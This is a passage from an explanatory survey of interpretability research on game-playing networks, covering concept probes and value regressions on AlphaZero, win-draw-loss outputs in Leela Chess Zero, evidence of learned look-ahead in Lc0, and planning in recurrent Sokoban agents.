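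Other researchers have focused on training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies mazes where the cheese is usually in one corner. It tries to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal by choosing training levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent gets. An agent that always heads to the corner has high regret in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether the way an agent was trained can predict which goal it will pursue in new situations. It compares agents from over 100 training procedures, testing each in more than 250 changed environments. These tests judge goals by the agents' behavior, so they don't require the value estimate to agree with the policy.

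## AlphaZero: which chess concepts account for the value estimate

AlphaZero uses its value estimate to choose every move, and its network learned to make this estimate from self-play alone. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues studied whether the estimate nevertheless reflects concepts that human players use, such as the worth of the pieces or the safety of the king. Their probes predict a chess concept from the network's activations, and a separate regression predicts the value estimate from the concepts. Both methods examine the network without the search.

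### Labels from an older chess program

A probe needs positions for which the value of the concept is already known. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation function. The function adds up terms for material (the total worth of the pieces), mobility, threats, space and so on. "King safety", for example, depends on which pieces attack the squares around the king and how well its pawns shelter it. The researchers also programmed 116 concepts of their own, mostly simpler facts such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

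The researchers chose Stockfish 8, which was already old at the time, because a book had compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail. Newer versions would also have been less suitable, since Stockfish made a neural network its main evaluation in 2020, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains.

The positions came from 100,000 human games. For most concepts, the researchers fitted the probes on 100,000 positions and tested them on another 30,000. They used the same positions for every checkpoint, so a change in a probe's score had to come from a change in the network.

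They fitted a separate linear probe for each concept, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many checkpoints over a million training steps. A layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty on the size of the weights made each probe rely on a small fraction of them. For a numerical concept, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's true value in a test position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The yes-or-no concepts had equal numbers of each answer, and their score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

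As controls, the researchers ran the probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. They also tried to predict random numbers from the activations, and those probes scored zero everywhere.

### Which concepts the probes could read

Many concepts followed one pattern. The score stayed low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, it climbed over roughly the first ten layers and then levelled off. Other concepts behaved differently, as results from the preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* show:

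| Concept | How well the probes could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Poorly before 16,000 steps; r² above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Better and better through the whole depth of the network |
| Stockfish's threats score | Best in an early layer, then much worse |
| Imbalance, such as having two bishops against a bishop and a knight | From early layers, but not from the last |
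| How many pieces each player has | Almost perfectly everywhere, including from the raw input |
| How many of a player's pawns stand on squares of their bishop's colour | Poorly even at its best |

The fall in later layers may mean that the network uses the information and then discards it, or that it keeps the information in a form a linear probe can't read. In either case, someone who looked only at the last layer would miss the information. Mnih and colleagues, for example, used only their network's last hidden layer to map *Space Invaders* screens.

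A low score can also result from the probe's limitations. Suppose one channel becomes active at the square of a queen that a player can capture. A good probe would need a weight for each of the 64 squares, but the penalty on weights may leave it with weights for only the most common squares. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this hurt the pawn concepts most, because a board usually has more pawns than any other type of piece.

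The researchers examined the most extreme 0.05% of one probe's errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. They think this is because Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the imminent loss of a queen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network does need to account for it. On this explanation, some of the probe's inaccuracy comes from the different tasks of the two evaluations. The explanation also implies that the network looks at least one move ahead, which later experiments tested directly on another chess network.

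A probe may score high by detecting something that is merely correlated with the concept. Testing for this by changing the position is hard, because changing one concept can also change another. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety exposes the king to check.

Similar results in other systems make it less likely that AlphaZero is a special case. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) probed smaller AlphaZero-style agents for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and found that they also encode many of the game's standard concepts. It also used behavioural tests to check whether the agents' play reflects those concepts. This goes further than the chess probes, because information that can be read from a network may have no effect on its play. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept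 discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pálsson and Björnsson found human-like concepts in the newer, network-based Stockfish.

### Predicting the value estimate from the pieces

The second method asks how much of AlphaZero's value estimate a few concepts can reproduce. The model is

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where the c's are the concept values for a position, the w's are weights to be fitted, and b is a constant. The tanh function squeezes any total into the range from −1 to 1, as the last step of AlphaZero's value head does. McGrath and colleagues chose the weights to minimise the average of |v̂ − v| over 100,000 positions, where v is the network's own estimate. They repeated the fit for each checkpoint.

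They began with the pieces alone. The five concepts were the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and the fit used only positions where at least one of these was not zero. Chess books usually value a knight or bishop at 3 pawns, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.1 for a pawn, 0.3 for a knight or bishop, 0.5 for a rook and 0.9 for a queen, with b = 0. Then

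- a player with an extra rook gets tanh(0.5) = 0.46;
- a player with an extra queen gets tanh(0.9) = 0.72;
- a player with both gets tanh(1.4) = 0.89.

The second extra piece adds less to v̂ than it would alone, because the game is already nearly won. Piece values therefore come from the weights rather than from changes in v̂. Dividing each weight by the pawn's gives 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 for the pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen.

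For AlphaZero, these ratios converged towards the conventional values after about 128,000 training steps, across three training runs. The agreement is striking because the network had not been told what any piece was worth. According to the preprint, the researchers minimised absolute errors because minimising squared errors "systematically underestimated piece weights". If they judged this against the conventional values, they chose the method partly because its results matched those values, which makes the agreement slightly less striking.

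The method can give other answers, though. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* had earlier made a similar comparison for versions of chess with altered rules, and found that piece values differed between them. A newer neural-network study, *PAWN* (2026), also examines piece values.

### From material to king safety

For the second fit, McGrath and colleagues replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's concepts: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. They divided each by its standard deviation. Without this step, a concept that Stockfish measures in large numbers would get a small weight even if it mattered a lot.

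At the start of training, none of the weights differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space were the first to become significant, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights grew substantially only from about 32,000, when the probes also began to detect many concepts. Imbalance got a very small weight at 32,000 steps and soon fell back to about zero. That drop fits the probe result, since a concept that is no longer linearly encoded in the last layer is unlikely to contribute much to the value head directly.

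The preprint gives a different timetable, with material starting at 16,000 steps and space appearing late with a low weight. A weight can be statistically distinguishable from zero long before it is large, which may explain part of the difference. In both versions, material comes early, and king safety and mobility become important later.

Kramnik's comparison of games between checkpoints, made before he had seen the other results, supports this order. He thought the 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely and lost games to the 32,000-step version because of it. He thought the 64,000-step version differed from the 32,000-step version mainly in how it handled king safety. The 64,000-step version won 79 of their 100 games and drew 20.

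The individual weights are harder to interpret. A player with more pieces usually also has more mobility and makes more threats, so the regression can divide the credit among these in several ways, just as the coin and the end wall could share credit in CoinRun. The weights also describe an average over positions from human games, so a different set of positions could give different weights. The regression uses only the value estimates, not the network's internal activations, so it would work equally well on a human player's judgements.

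*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies the same Stockfish concepts to moves instead of to the value. At each layer of a chess network, it takes the probabilities that the layer would give to the possible moves and works out the expected change in a concept:

expected change = Σ p(m) × (concept after move m − concept before)

If a layer gives 60% probability to a move that raises king safety by 2 and 40% to one that lowers it by 1, the expected change in king safety is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Comparing this value across layers can show whether later layers favour safer moves than earlier ones do. But it measures only the effect of the preferred moves, which the network may prefer for reasons other than king safety.

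### What the fit leaves out

The difference v − v̂ is the part of the value estimate that the model can't reproduce. It has several ordinary sources, so not all of it should be treated as knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack.

- Concepts can interact. An exposed king is far more dangerous when the opponent still has a queen, but the model gives king safety one weight for every position.
- The formula may differ from what the network has learned. AlphaZero could rate king safety in a way that a grandmaster would accept and Stockfish's formula doesn't capture.
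- The six concepts omit many familiar ones, such as passed pawns, which have no enemy pawns in their way.
- AlphaZero's estimate may simply be wrong.

Two positions can have the same values for all six concepts even though White has a forced checkmate in the first and nothing special in the second. The model must give both the same v̂. If AlphaZero gives 0.95 to the first and 0.10 to the second, most of the gap comes from a tactic that any strong player could explain.

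One could study the leftover part by collecting the positions where v and v̂ differ most and looking for what they have in common, as the researchers did with the probe's errors. Searching deeply from those positions with a stronger program would then help distinguish AlphaZero's accurate evaluations from its mistakes.

### Separate chances of winning, drawing and losing

Some of the information the regression misses is not in v either, because v combines wins, draws and losses into one expected score. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source program based on AlphaZero, also used a single value until 2019, when its developers replaced it with three outputs for the probabilities of a win (W), a draw (D) and a loss (L). Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives the reasons for the change.

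The old value can still be recovered as v = W − L. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, knowing v and D is enough to work out the other two:

W = (1 − D + v) / 2 and L = (1 − D − v) / 2

The new outputs therefore add exactly one piece of information, the chance of a draw. It can matter a great deal:

| Position | Win | Draw | Loss | v | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet and level | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0 | 50% |
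| Sharp and level | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0 | 50% |
| Safe advantage | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.30 | 65% |
| Risky advantage | 65% | 0% | 35% | 0.30 | 65% |

A player who needs only a draw to win a tournament should prefer the quiet position, and one who must win the game should prefer the sharp one. A program that maximises v rates the two equally. One measure of a position's risk is the variance of the result, W + L − (W − L)², which is 0.10 for the quiet position and 0.90 for the sharp one.

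The same applies to a whole game. *Chess Strategy Using WDL Numbers* (2023) points to one of Lc0's own examples, a drawn game that looks uneventful on a normal graph because the single score stayed near zero throughout. *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* instead plots the win, draw and loss probabilities, to distinguish a draw in which both players fought to win from one in which neither did.

Separate outputs could also change which concepts appear to matter. If both kings are exposed, a draw is less likely, so W and L both rise while v may stay at zero. A regression on v would then give exposure on both sides almost no weight, but a regression on D would give it substantial weight.

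The score that chess software usually displays also hides this. The standard protocol for chess programs requires an evaluation in pawns, so Lc0 converts its probabilities into that unit. A score of +1.00 from Lc0 doesn't mean that one side has an extra pawn, or even that the advantage comes from material.

The three probabilities still depend on who is playing. Haque (2021) describes two kinds of Lc0 network. One learns by playing itself. The other, which is stronger and plays in tournaments, learns from records of games between networks of the first kind. Neither learns how often people would draw from a given position. Lc0 (2023) announced a way to rescale the outputs to make them more realistic.

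### Activations drawn on the chessboard

Probes and regressions can find only concepts that a researcher has listed. To look for others, McGrath and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation, the method that Hilton and colleagues used on CoinRun, directly to AlphaZero's activations. In each layer, every square of the board has 256 activations, one per channel. The method reduced these to 36 numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, called a factor. A factor's strengths on the 64 squares can be overlaid on the board as a picture.

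The researchers fitted the factors on 10,000 positions and drew them for 50 others chosen at random. With 36 factors at each of 20 layers, there were 720 to look at. The preprint describes a few that seemed to make sense:

- In the first layer, one factor marks squares that a player's pieces can reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away and in one direction. Longer moves appear in later layers, since each convolution combines only neighbouring squares.
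- In the third layer, a factor is stronger on squares that more of the opponent's pieces can move to. This would help in working out an exchange.
- Another factor seems to show the current player's possible moves, with darker squares for better ones. In one example, it marks an undefended enemy queen.

McGrath and colleagues call these results preliminary and say that most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. The names they gave to factors fitted most of the random positions, but they would treat a name as definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changed the input. The pictures also assume that an activation at a square concerns that square, but the network may not store information this way. Leela Zero's Go network, for example, uses activations along the edge of the board to store information about passing.

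A second type of picture shows which pieces on which squares tended to accompany high values of a single activation, over 1.4 million positions. These pictures can be plausible but misleading. In one, a first-layer activation near the centre of the board appeared to respond to rooks in the corners, though that layer combines only nearby squares. The activation actually detects a pattern of central pieces that is common in the opening, when the rooks are usually still in their corners.

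### Finding concepts to teach to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier study, tried to find concepts that people did not already know. They looked for plans behind AlphaZero's moves, using its search as well as its network. They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which corresponds to an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one.

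For each position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose with inferior ones that it had also examined. They then looked for a vector v (a direction in the space of activations, not the value estimate) that separates them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ lists the activations after t moves of the chosen line, zₜ⁻ lists those of an inferior line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small leaves most entries at zero. An all-zero vector satisfies the inequality as written, so the method also needs some minimum gap between its two sides. If v represented active pieces, for example, the chosen line would score higher for activity at every step. For a plan meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

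This produces many vectors that fit only one position or represent familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues removed these in two stages. The first kept only concepts that another program could learn. For each concept, they took an early AlphaZero checkpoint that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the rest. To pass, it had to learn more than a checkpoint trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Choosing a checkpoint with so little initial agreement eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

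The second stage measured novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in which each set varies. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the grandmasters', no matter how many directions they used. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would have passed both stages.

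"Novel" here means that human games contain less of the pattern as AlphaZero's network represents it. The test is a reasonable filter, but it can't establish that nobody had thought of the concept, because a grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely get to play it.

Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Each attempted four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

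| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move by Black, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to later trade a queen for a bishop and a knight. White loses three points in that trade by conventional piece values, yet AlphaZero's value estimate favors White. A regression on piece counts would get this position badly wrong, and the part of the value estimate that piece counts don't explain seems here to include something that a top player missed.

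The overall gain is encouraging but uncertain. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept is one observation and gains are in whole puzzles, these counts and this average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. That would put the average less than three standard errors above zero. The 13 results also come from only four people.

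Even if the gain was real, the players may not have learned the particular concepts. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may only have led them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that such experienced players already look for unusual ideas. The researchers could have tested it by having a second group study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The scoring could also have missed some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, notes that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round but then chose another.

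The preprint also describes an intervention, using vectors for known strategic themes. The researchers replaced a layer's activations z with

(1 − α)z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v

where α sets the strength of the change and β the size of the added vector. The policy then solved more puzzles on the matching theme, and vectors that had identified their theme more accurately helped more. This is evidence that these directions affect the choice of move, which neither the probes nor the value regression could provide.

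With β at 0.01, the edit mostly shrinks the original activations. At α = 0.5, it halves them and adds a vector only 0.5% as long as the original. Shrinking alone might change the policy. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate vectors is better evidence because the shrinkage is the same for both. The test measured only the policy's moves, so it doesn't show whether the same vectors change the value estimate.

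## Chess and Sokoban networks: do activations hold future moves?

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) normally searches many continuations before it moves. Its network can also play without search, processing each position once and choosing the move to which its policy gives the highest probability. A bot that plays this way has reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far above most amateurs. The network's layers may work out later moves internally, or they may only recognise patterns that usually go with good moves.

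A network could choose many good moves by recognizing patterns. For example, a knight that attacks the king and queen at once usually wins the queen, and a network could learn to value that pattern without representing the capture. However, Lc0's policy learned to predict the moves that a search had preferred, and working out a few moves internally would have improved those predictions. Raiman and colleagues had decoded forecasts from OpenAI Five's hidden state and claimed on that basis that it plans. Researchers studying chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban also changed the activations to see whether the moves changed.

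### Positions that a weak network gets wrong

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for positions where simple patterns would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. In their numbering, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies with the second, and the player makes the third. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

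- A small network with 390,000 weights gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Lc0's network, with 109 million weights, gave each of them at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, which suggests that the reply is more or less forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the total. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn captures it. The move is a blunder if judged only by the pieces lost, but White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

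### Replacing the activations of one square

Lc0's network has 15 layers, and each layer produces 768 activations for every square of the board, so researchers can study a single square in a single layer, such as h4 in layer 10. Jenner and colleagues did this using activation patching, which Du had used on ladders in Leela Zero. While the network processed a puzzle, they replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from a slightly altered copy of the puzzle, then checked whether the network gave the winning move a lower probability.

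A completely different board would change nearly every activation, so the researchers only added or removed a pawn, or moved another piece. They kept only alterations that cut Lc0's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly changed the small network's output. The difference between the boards therefore mattered for some reason that the small network missed.

They measured the effect in log-odds:

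log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

effect = log-odds(p_original) − log-odds(p_patched)

A move with a probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. An effect of 1.88 lowers the log-odds to −1.88, or a probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 13%. The same effect lowers a move's probability from 90% to 58%, or from 99% to 94%, so it looks small in percentage terms when the starting probability is close to 100%.

Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 had an average effect of 1.88. For comparison, the researchers patched the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the first move's destination. Those squares had an average effect of 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. This is a demanding comparison because it sets one square chosen in advance against the most influential of 61.

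The important square also changed from layer to layer. In the example, the altered square, h6, mattered most in the early layers. The rook's future destination, h4, became important in the middle layers, and the knight's destination, g6, mattered most at the end, where the network computes the probability of the knight move. The destination of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much processing.

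Patching shows that the network depends on information stored at h4, but not what that information is. A pattern detector might also store information there, such as that a rook can reach h4 and that the black king is in line with that square. Jenner and colleagues therefore examined how the information travels through the network and whether it identifies the third move.

### From the third move back to the first

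Attention heads move information between squares. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, which set how much information one square receives from the other. The network recomputes these weights for every position. Patching the outputs of the network's 360 heads one at a time singled out head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12).

In 29.8% of the puzzles, this head's largest weight carried information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in just over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to take the move's probability from 50% to 18%. This had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. In most puzzles the drop was smaller than 1.5, so the network must have other routes for this information.

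Other heads connect squares that a particular piece can move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the network could use the rook heads to compute what the rook would attack from there. To test this, they blocked information from leaving h4 through the rook heads, except to the rook's current square. In 60% of the longer puzzles, blocking the heads that matched the third move's piece had an effect of at least 1.5. Blocking the heads of other pieces, or a random square, had little effect. This is better evidence of look-ahead than the patching result, because the network seems to need information about what a piece would attack from a square it has not yet reached.

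Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's destination. It scores each square y by combining the activations there with those at the first move's destination:

P(third move goes to y) = softmax( h_yᵀ M h_first + c )

Here h_y and h_first are the two lists of activations, M is a table of weights fitted in training, and c is a constant. The softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe was right on 92% of new puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. Accuracy this high is possible only because the puzzles have forced lines that Lc0 solves. In an ordinary position, the third move depends on the opponent's reply, so no probe could predict it so well.

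The three kinds of evidence are consistent, but they come from unusual positions, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Lc0 looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves end on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The figure for the original puzzles is 47%. In the other 17% of the selected puzzles, the effects were weaker, and the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other 4,095 weights combined. The researchers chose their filters by reading puzzles and did not adjust them to improve the results. The selection is therefore unlikely to have created the finding, but it limits how widely the finding applies.

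### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the experiments on lines of five and seven moves. Probes became less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move, the player's fourth, they did only slightly better than probes on a random network. Patching the seventh move's destination square also had a small effect, so seven moves seems close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

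The effect of the fifth move depended heavily on where the pieces landed. It was strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere, but weak when the player's fifth move went to the square the opponent had just occupied. The same pattern mostly held for the third move and, less consistently, for the seventh. Head L12H12 carried information from the destinations of both the third and fifth moves, and was most important when the line ended in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, had more effect in lines without checkmate.

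Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Using the same head for different future moves suggests a general method that the network applies at several depths. But a head that works for some patterns of captures and not for others looks more like a collection of learned tactics.

Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line in each puzzle. Cruz also looked for positions in which Lc0 gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, with a clear continuation after both. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met all the conditions. In many of these, patching the destination square of the third move in one line made the first move of the other line more likely.

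So information about both continuations can affect the output at the same time. This doesn't show that the network compares the two lines. It could score the two moves separately and compare them only at the output, where the policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one move raises that of the others. Where both lines had the pattern of captures that L12H12 responds to, Cruz found that the head carried information back along each line without mixing them.

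### When a later layer drops the right move

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* tests whether a network that represents the winning continuation also plays the winning move. The researchers read a policy from every layer of a single network using the logit lens, which leaves out what later layers would add and passes the remaining activations to the policy head. This gives each layer a preferred move, so the layers can play one another.

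In a tournament of this kind, the rating rose from 351 for the input alone to 993 after layer 5 and only 1,082 after layer 10, then climbed to 2,268 at the final output. The middle layers' move rankings had almost no correlation with the final ranking. The network therefore doesn't form a rough answer early and gradually strengthen it.

The study calls a puzzle "forgotten" if an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Filtering much as Jenner and colleagues did left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. In 97%, the network's value head gave a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. A program that chose between those two moves by comparing the resulting positions, as TD-Gammon does,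 would therefore nearly always have chosen the correct one.

The network still showed signs of look-ahead. Patching the third move's destination had the same pattern of effects as before, though somewhat smaller. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate, setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero lowered the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network never plays the winning first move in forgotten puzzles, so using the decoded winning line to predict its play would always give the wrong first move.

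Chance could explain some of these cases. The middle layers tend to favour checks and captures, most of the correct moves are checks or captures, and each puzzle has many intermediate policies, any of which might happen to match the correct move. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step and lost that rank only in the calculation after it. A chance match in a weak early policy is a poor explanation for those puzzles, though it is harder to rule out for the rest.

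The researchers explain this as a learned preference for safety. To test the explanation, they compared the expected changes in Stockfish's concepts from layer to layer. Earlier layers favoured attacking moves, while later ones put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then changed the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 92.4% of an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, up from 88.6%, and recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

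This is good evidence that the preference for safety affects the output, but weaker evidence that it overrides a finished calculation, because the changed network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. The change seems to have made the network more aggressive in general, which helps on puzzles because their solutions are often attacks. The network gained 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

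Training does not seem to have rewarded the safe move. When the researchers ran the search that generates Lc0's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. In actual play, enough search also corrects the mistake.

### Arrows on a Sokoban grid

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid of walls and open floor and must push every box onto a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the level impossible. The agents in the following studies trained on levels with four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area. They use DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. DRC has no tree search and no separate model for predicting what an action will do. Its three recurrent layers run three times before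 each move, and each run is called a tick. The hidden state has a separate set of activations for each square, so researchers can look for information about a square in that square's activations.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They suspected that a Sokoban agent would store its plan as two facts about each square:

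- Agent Approach Direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right or never. The researchers let the agent finish a level and then labelled every earlier moment with what it went on to do. Their linear probes used only the 32 activations at a single square, yet they were far more accurate than probes given at most a 3 × 3 patch of the raw board. The activations at one square therefore summarise information from a much wider area, which any forecast of the agent's route would need.

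When the predictions were drawn as arrows over the level, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. The paths grew during the first few moves, often several at once, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In one level, the arrows first marked a direct route that could not work and then changed to a longer one. In another, the path from one box changed to lead to a different target.

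Bush and colleagues take these changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. The examples fit that interpretation, but there are only a few, and the researchers selected them. A network that steadily improved its forecasts without comparing alternatives could also produce a wrong arrow at first and the right one later.

### Extra time before the first move

If the agent builds its plan step by step, more computation should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The probes' forecasts of its later moves became more accurate over those ticks. The training checkpoints whose activations predicted future moves well were also the ones that solved more levels when given this extra time.

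In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied another DRC agent. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, with the largest gains on levels that have long solutions. In the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the agent without them pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, sometimes blocking another box. More than 16 extra steps made it do slightly worse.

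The agent also walked in circles without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, even though every step carries a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training favoured this pacing because it gives the network time to complete its plan. Several results support them:

- The decoded plans were less accurate at the start of a circle than at matched moments elsewhere, with F1 scores of 51% and 68%, and they improved faster during the circle.
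- Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

They also retrained the agent with an action that let it wait for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agent waited instead of circling, while the total number of steps it spent on the two stayed about the same. Together these tests are strong evidence that the pause itself is useful, and the first also shows that the plan changes during it.

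### Making the agent take the long way

To test whether the agent follows the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. The agent had to walk to another part of the level in one type and push a box to a target in the other. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

Each possible answer in a probe has its own list of 32 weights. Adding this list to the activations at a square makes the probe more likely to give that answer there. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random lists of similar size.

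| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights changed the agent's route surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between attempts. Disturbing the activations along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where the random weights almost never worked. In the published examples, the decoded arrows also showed the rest of the long route, although the researchers had marked only its first step, so the change seems to have altered the whole plan as well as the next action.

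Taufeeque and colleagues object that these handcrafted levels are too easy. They tested their own agent on hard levels from a standard collection, using a more precise change:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − p·h)

Here h is the list of activations, p is the probe's weights for the chosen direction, and α is the score the researchers want the probe to give. If the score is 5 and α is 30, the formula raises the score to 30 with the smallest possible change to h. If the score is already above 30, the formula changes nothing. The researchers also set the scores for the other answers to zero.

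On these levels, the change made a box go in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. The agent often didn't follow directions that would have left a box stuck. The rate rose to 82.5% when success meant that any of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious dead end. For the agent's own direction, the two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. If the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually returned to a better one.

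The agent's future steps could therefore be read from the activations, but this information had little influence on its moves. In the levels built by Bush and colleagues, the same kind of information determined the route almost every time. The agents and methods also differed, but the levels probably explain much of the difference in results. The agent has a real choice of route when it must walk a long way without pushing anything, whereas in a hard level its planned pushes largely determine where it has to stand.

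### Weights that extend a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the network's plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers, and identified 59 that they called path channels. Some of these activate on the squares from which a box will move in a particular direction. Others do the same for the agent, or combine several directions.

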